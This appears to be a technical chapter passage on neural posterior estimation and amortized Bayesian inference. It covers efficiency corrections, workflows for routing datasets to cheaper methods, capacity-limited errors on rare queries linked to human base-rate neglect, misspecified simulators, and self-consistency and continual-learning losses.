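Su, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, added six parameters that measure departures from general relativity. After training, analysing two events took 38 minutes and 4.4 hours, compared with 177 and 238 hours for conventional sampling, and the results agreed. One event showed a mild departure from the theory. To see whether noise could explain it, they analysed 1,000 simulated signals that obey general relativity, and 11.5% showed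 a departure at least as large. Conventional sampling, at 177 hours per signal, would have needed 20 years of computing to do the same.

The initial answer can be good even when efficiency is low. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) reports very close agreement between DINGO and nested sampling on simulated signals for a planned space-based detector, but an efficiency of only 0.05%. Efficiency reflects errors in the joint distribution of all the parameters, which can be large even when the distribution of each parameter alone looks right. At 0.05%, 100,000 draws provide only about 50 effective draws from the corrected joint posterior.

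### Sending each dataset to the cheapest adequate method

Applying the full correction to every dataset wastes time if the network is already accurate on most of them. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, propose three steps of increasing cost:

1. Accept the network's draws if a summary of the dataset lies close enough to the summaries of the training data. The threshold rejects the most distant 5% of training datasets.
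2. Otherwise, apply Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, which fits a curve to the largest weights and replaces them with smoothed values. The curve's shape parameter $\hat k$ measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. Accept the result if $\hat k\le 0.7$, because above that value the number of draws needed quickly becomes impractical.
3. Otherwise, run 2,048 short Markov chains that start from the network's draws. Accept the result if the chains agree closely by a standard measure of convergence.

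They tested the workflow on four problems. The first was fitting a distribution of extreme values, with test data from a prior twice as wide as the training prior. The second was a regression with yes-or-no outcomes. The other two used real data, from mice judging visual stimuli and from people making quick decisions.

| Problem | Datasets | Accepted from network | Accepted after weighting | Accepted after MCMC | Workflow, minutes | MCMC for all, minutes |
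|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 15 | 85 |
| Yes-or-no regression | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 5 | 688 |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 659 | 11,594 |

Including training, the workflow took half a day in total instead of about ten days. It left 183 datasets unresolved, which needed longer MCMC runs or a revised model. Starting the chains from the network's draws shortened the warm-up on the extreme-value and decision problems, even though the earlier steps had rejected those draws. These starting points made little difference on the regression, and random ones did better at first on the mouse data.

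The first step is the weakest part, and it handles most of the datasets. It tests whether a dataset resembles the training data, not whether the network's answer is right. Li and colleagues found that it sometimes accepts poor draws, and they recommend sending every dataset to the second step when accuracy matters. At the rate in their decision problem, this would add about seven hours. If no further datasets failed the second check, the workflow would then be about 11 times as fast as MCMC instead of 18 times.

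### What remains of the speed advantage

In the gravitational-wave studies, most of the query time goes into simulating waveforms for the likelihood rather than running the network. DINGO produces uncorrected draws within a minute, but corrected draws take up to ten hours with the detailed signal model. This is still much faster than conventional sampling, partly because the draws are independent and many processors can weight them at once, whereas each step of a Markov chain can only start after the previous one finishes.

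Kofler and colleagues' network also took 9.5 days to train on eight graphics processors, which makes sense for analysing a catalogue of events but not a single event.

Over many queries, the difficult ones take most of the computing time. In the decision problem, only 4.5% of the datasets reached the third step, but they took 80% of the total time. If 4.5% of queries need a full MCMC run of average length, processing the whole collection can be at most about 22 times as fast as running MCMC on every query, even if the network answers the rest instantly. A better network helps mainly by reducing the share of queries that need MCMC.

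None of these corrections apply directly to simulators without a computable likelihood. Users of these simulators must either rely on training for accuracy or first build an approximate likelihood, which adds an error that weighting can't remove.

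## Rare queries and data that training did not cover

Correcting every answer by sampling takes time and requires a computable likelihood, so users often rely on the network's uncorrected output. This output is least reliable for data unlike the training data. Some data are possible under the generative model but rare, so training gives them little weight. Other data are very unlikely to have come from the model, in which case even exact inference may mislead. Training partly on real data can reduce the network's own error in the second case, but it does not correct the model.

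### What an average does to rare queries

A large enough network can be exact on every query, however often each one appears in training. A smaller network has to give up accuracy somewhere, and because training minimises an average over queries, errors on rare queries add least to that average. Suppose a network is so small that it must give the same answer to two queries. The right answer is 0.9 for the first, which makes up 95% of training, and 0.3 for the second. The shared answer that minimises the average reverse KL is 0.89. Its error is 0.001 nats on the common query and 0.75 nats on the rare one, but the average is only 0.04 nats.

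If the second query were the common one, the best shared answer would be close to 0.3. The same network can therefore make opposite errors after training on different mixes of queries.

### Neglect of base rates and of evidence

People also make opposite errors when they update probabilities. In one study, Kahneman and Tversky described a man and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. They told one group that 30% of the people in the sample were engineers and the other group that 70% were. Under Bayes' rule, the odds in the two groups should differ by a factor of 5.4, but the average answers differed by only five percentage points. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. In other experiments people react too little to the evidence, an error called conservatism.

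*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that both errors come from a limited-capacity inference network in the brain. The network learns which information usually matters for the queries it receives, and underuses the rest. Training requires only the joint probability of hypotheses and data, so people could learn this way without being told the right answers.

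Most of the evidence comes from experiments with two urns, R and B. Participants know the prior probability of each urn and its mix of red and blue balls. They see some draws $d$ and judge which urn the balls came from. Psychologists summarise the judgements $Q$ with two weights:

$$\log\frac{Q(R\mid d)}{Q(B\mid d)}=\alpha_P\log\frac{P(R)}{P(B)}+\alpha_L\log\frac{P(d\mid R)}{P(d\mid B)}.$$

Exact inference has $\alpha_P=\alpha_L=1$. Suppose one urn is 70% red and the other 30% red, both are equally likely beforehand, and seven of ten draws are red. The exact probability of the mostly red urn is 0.97, but someone with $\alpha_L=0.5$ would estimate it as 0.84.

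A meta-analysis by Benjamin found that $\alpha_L$ is usually below 1, and that it falls as samples get larger and the urns easier to tell apart. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, trained a network with two hidden units on the problems from 15 such experiments and reproduced all three findings. The network gave nearly the same answer whenever the exact log-odds exceeded 5, a probability of 99.3%. Large samples and very different urns often produce such extreme log-odds, so the network under-reacted most in those cases. It also underweighted the prior. With eight hidden units, both errors almost disappeared.

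The mix of training queries also affected the two-unit network. When 90% of the training problems had draws that gave almost no information about the urn, nearly all its answers fell between about 0.27 and 0.73, even when the evidence was strong.

### An experiment that changed the mix of queries

Predicting new errors is a stronger test than fitting known ones, so Dasgupta reports an experiment in which 201 people first played eight rounds of an urn game. One group had informative priors (0.7 to 0.9) and nearly uninformative draws, and the other had the reverse. Both groups and networks trained on the same games then played the same two test rounds.

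| Earlier rounds | Weight on prior, people | Weight on prior, network | Weight on evidence, people | Weight on evidence, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative priors | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Informative evidence | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

People gave more weight to whichever source had been informative before, as the theory predicts. But the earlier rounds shifted people's weights by only 0.10 and 0.22, compared with about 0.5 for the network. Either people have more capacity than the model, or they don't rely only on a learned mapping.

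In the taxi problem, 15% of a city's cabs are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a cab was green. The exact probability that it was green is 41%. People pay more attention to the base rate if they answer the question for two different rates than if they see only one. The theory also offers a partial explanation for this, because a network that sees only one rate in training isn't trained to change its answers with the rate. However, the network could still get the answers right by building that single rate into them, so the theory doesn't fully explain why people who see one rate get that case wrong.

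### Rival explanations

One early explanation of conservatism was that people misjudge how variable samples are. This can't explain why they under-react to a single ball, because participants know the proportions in each urn. Another explanation was that people avoid extreme answers. If they simply adjusted every exact answer towards the middle, they would give the same response to problems with the same exact answer, but their responses differ.

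In one experiment by Griffin and Tversky, participants judged which side of a biased coin came up 60% of the time. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in 17 are equally strong evidence for heads (77%), because only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters. Participants responded more to the proportion of heads (fitted weight 0.81) than to the number of spins (0.31), which implies more confidence after three heads in three spins. The two-unit network had the same bias, with weights of 0.67 and 0.48.

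A fixed weight on the prior can also describe base-rate neglect. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* simulates people who multiply their prior log-odds by 0.88 at each step. After eight beads drawn one at a time, the first bead counts 41% as much as the last, so the model predicts that people favour recent evidence. But a fixed weight can't explain why the weight changed with earlier rounds in the urn game.

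Another explanation is that people mentally draw a few samples from the posterior and adjust their estimate towards typical answers. If all five samples favour a hypothesis, a uniform prior over answers moves the estimate from 1 to 6/7. This explains why judgements are biased towards one half and vary most near it. Dasgupta's network reproduces both patterns without any sampling, so we can't use them to choose between the two accounts. Both accounts could also be true, since a learned network could supply the samples.

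### Whether such errors are rational

On the resource-rational view, a reasoner should be judged by how well it trades accuracy against computation, rather than by whether its inference is exact. Dasgupta takes this view of the network's errors. A network with two hidden units can't be right on every query, and errors on unusual queries reduce its average accuracy least. Kosoy's optimal estimators rest on a similar idea, because they only have to do as well as any other estimator with the same computing time.

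Many psychologists and behavioural economists argue instead that people use simple rules rather than probabilistic inference. One such rule is to judge whether someone is an engineer by how closely he resembles a typical engineer, which explains base-rate neglect. Explaining conservatism requires a different rule, and therefore a theory of how people choose between rules. Most such theories assume that people get feedback on their answers, but feedback is often unavailable.

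A more general objection is that almost any error is optimal for some limit on computation and some mix of queries, and nobody has measured either for everyday reasoning. The urn game partly answers this objection, because the experimenters set the mix in advance, but the limit on computation remains an assumption. A network with eight hidden units solves these problems almost perfectly, and a brain can surely devote eight neurons to them. Dasgupta replies that the network is an idealisation whose units don't correspond to neurons, and that real brains must also cope with noise and with inputs that aren't already expressed as probabilities. The simulations do at least use the same network settings in almost every experiment.

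Insufficient training may also explain why human inference is suboptimal. *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* suggests this, noting that the accuracy of its networks depends on the number of training trials. Practice should eliminate errors caused by too little training, but errors caused by limited capacity should persist as long as the queries remain varied.

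### Rare data and impossible data

More training also helps a machine with data that are merely rare. Suppose again that $\theta$ has a standard normal prior and $x$ is $\theta$ plus standard normal noise. The absolute value of $x$ exceeds 5 in about 0.04% of simulations. A training set of 1,024 simulations will probably contain no such value, but a set of a million will contain about 400.

Drawing $\theta$ from a broader prior would produce such values more often, but it would also change the exact posterior. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) warns that broad priors can generate simulations with numerical faults, and that the network wastes capacity on them.

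A network would still return an answer for data that the model can't produce, but there is no exact posterior to compare it with. In the alarm example, the alarm sounds whenever cause A is present, and a second sensor lights up only when A is present. If the sensor is lit and the alarm is silent, the data have probability zero and Bayes' rule gives 0/0.

Wrong models more often give the data a small positive probability. A model is misspecified if the real data don't follow the distribution it implies. Suppose that in the normal example the true $\theta$ is 1, but the instrument reads 4 units too high and shows 5. Exact inference under the assumed model gives a posterior mean of 2.5, which is 1.5 too high because the model is wrong. A network that returns 4 adds another 1.5 of error by approximating the posterior badly. A network that returns 1 also approximates the posterior badly, but happens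 to match the true value.

The two errors behave differently as data accumulate. With many readings from the faulty instrument, the exact posterior concentrates on 5, the value whose predictions are closest to the real data. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) calls this kind of estimate "wrong-yet-interpretable". The network's own error can't be interpreted this way, because training never constrained its output for these data. In the error formula for prior-data fitted networks, a wrong model contributes to the prior error, which calibration tests on simulated data can't detect.

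### Changing the model or the data

One solution is to simulate the mismatch, so that the new model allows data that the old one ruled out. Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, did this for small clinical studies that borrow data from earlier patients. Their simulator produced pairs of studies that differed in the patients, the outcomes, both or neither. When outcomes differed strongly, the trained network's bias was as little as a fifth of that of the best conventional method. The network needed about 8 milliseconds per pair, roughly a thousandth of the time MCMC took. But they stress that the approximation is valid only for the kinds of mismatch that the simulator includes.

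*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) instead learns a model of the mismatch from data. This improved calibration on several benchmarks where the simulator was wrong. Other methods train the network to produce similar summaries for simulated and real data. Olischläger and colleagues point out that this matching changes the target to a posterior for adjusted data. These methods may all bring the answer closer to the truth, but none is designed to recover the exact posterior of the original model.

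Extra computation on the query can help too, even without a likelihood. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) tested this on 100 real radio measurements, each a series of 801 values, with a four-parameter simulator known to be wrong. After the network's first answer, a Markov chain sampled other parameter values, and summaries of the resulting simulations were compared with those of the real data. This markedly improved predictions of the measurements. The paper suggests that the part of the network that summarises data handles unfamiliar data better than the part that turns summaries into a posterior. Better predictions don't show that the parameters are right, because a wrong simulator can fit the data best with wrong parameters.

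### Self-consistency losses

Bayes' rule offers a way to train on real data without changing the target. Rearranging it gives

$$p(x)=\frac{p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)}{p(\theta\mid x)},$$

and the left side doesn't depend on $\theta$. The ratio on the right must therefore be the same for every parameter value. If $q$ replaces the posterior, any variation in the ratio reveals an error. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, penalise the variance of its logarithm:

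$$\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big[\log p(\theta)+\log p(x\mid\theta)-\log q(\theta\mid x)\big].$$

This loss doesn't use the true parameters, so $x$ can be a real observation whose parameters are unknown. If the variance is zero over all parameter values where the posterior is nonzero, $q$ must be proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Both $q$ and the posterior have a total probability of 1, so they are equal. This holds for data from any source, so adding the loss to ordinary training on simulations doesn't move the minimum.

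In the alarm example, the forward-KL fit has a ratio of 0.36 for "A alone" and "B alone" but 0.036 for "both", so the loss pushes the network to make "both" less likely. The reverse-KL fit that treats A as certain has a ratio of 0.1 for each of the two states it can produce. The exact value is 0.19, but the variance over the network's own draws is zero, so the loss doesn't penalise the network for missing "B alone". Mishra and colleagues use the network's own draws in their experiments, but training on simulations should prevent this failure because it penalises the network for missing possible states.

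### What they repair

The first test had ten unknown means with standard normal priors, and one noisy observation of each. A network trained on 1,024 simulated datasets failed once all ten observations were near 2, where its posterior collapsed to almost zero width. About 3% of simulated datasets lie at least that far from the centre, so the failure began with data that were uncommon but far from impossible. Adding a self-consistency loss on 32 unlabelled datasets centred on 3 gave almost perfect posteriors, even for observations far beyond 3. Even four unlabelled datasets clearly helped, but unlabelled data that resembled the simulations did not. The exact posterior mean in this test is half the observation, a simple rule that is unusually easy to extrapolate.

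A harder test used air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States between 2004 and 2019. The model predicts each year's change in passenger numbers from the previous change, household debt and income per person. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the network's posterior and one from Stan, the MCMC program. This distance is how far probability must move on average to turn one distribution into the other.

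| Parameter | Simulations only | With 4 countries | With 8 countries | With all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Effect of previous change | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Effect of debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Effect of income | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| Noise (logarithm) | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 |

The network came very close to Stan's results only when its training included every country in the test. With four countries, the noise estimate hardly improved. The loss therefore works best on the data it uses, and its benefit for other data varies.

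Self-consistency removes the network's error but does not correct errors in the assumed model. With the faulty instrument, it would move the network's answer to 2.5, the exact posterior mean under that model, although the true value is 1.

The method also requires a prior and a likelihood that can be computed. Mishra and colleagues show that otherwise the loss has false solutions. In one, the network always returns the prior and the learned likelihood is the same for all parameters. In their tests, the loss still helped when a second network learned the likelihood from the same simulations, jointly with the posterior, but less than with a known likelihood. The posterior network's density must also be quick to compute, which makes diffusion models impractical. Because the loss can take extreme values while the network is still poor, training has to include simulations, at least at the start.

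### New data and forgetting

If real data arrive in batches, one can keep training the network on each new batch, but Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, found that this can undo earlier learning. They first trained a network on simulated regressions, then trained it on one simulated and nine real datasets in turn, using only self-consistency losses. By the end, its answers on earlier datasets were often worse than before it had seen any real data. The cause is again that the objective is an average, which gives no weight to data that are no longer in it.

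Keeping a few old observations and mixing them into later training largely solved the problem. One sample of 100 observations from each earlier dataset was enough in the regression test. The air traffic test required keeping data from at least seven of the 15 countries. The alternative was to keep no data and penalise changes to the weights that had mattered most for earlier datasets. This reduced forgetting, but in the regression test the results were only slightly better than with simulations alone.

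Retraining for the current dataset only also gave accurate answers. But every new dataset then needs its own training run, so amortisation saves less computation.

In a third test, on eight sets of human decision times, the network forgot little even without these precautions. The datasets resembled one another, with 90–95% correct responses and average times between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds, so training on one probably helped with the rest.
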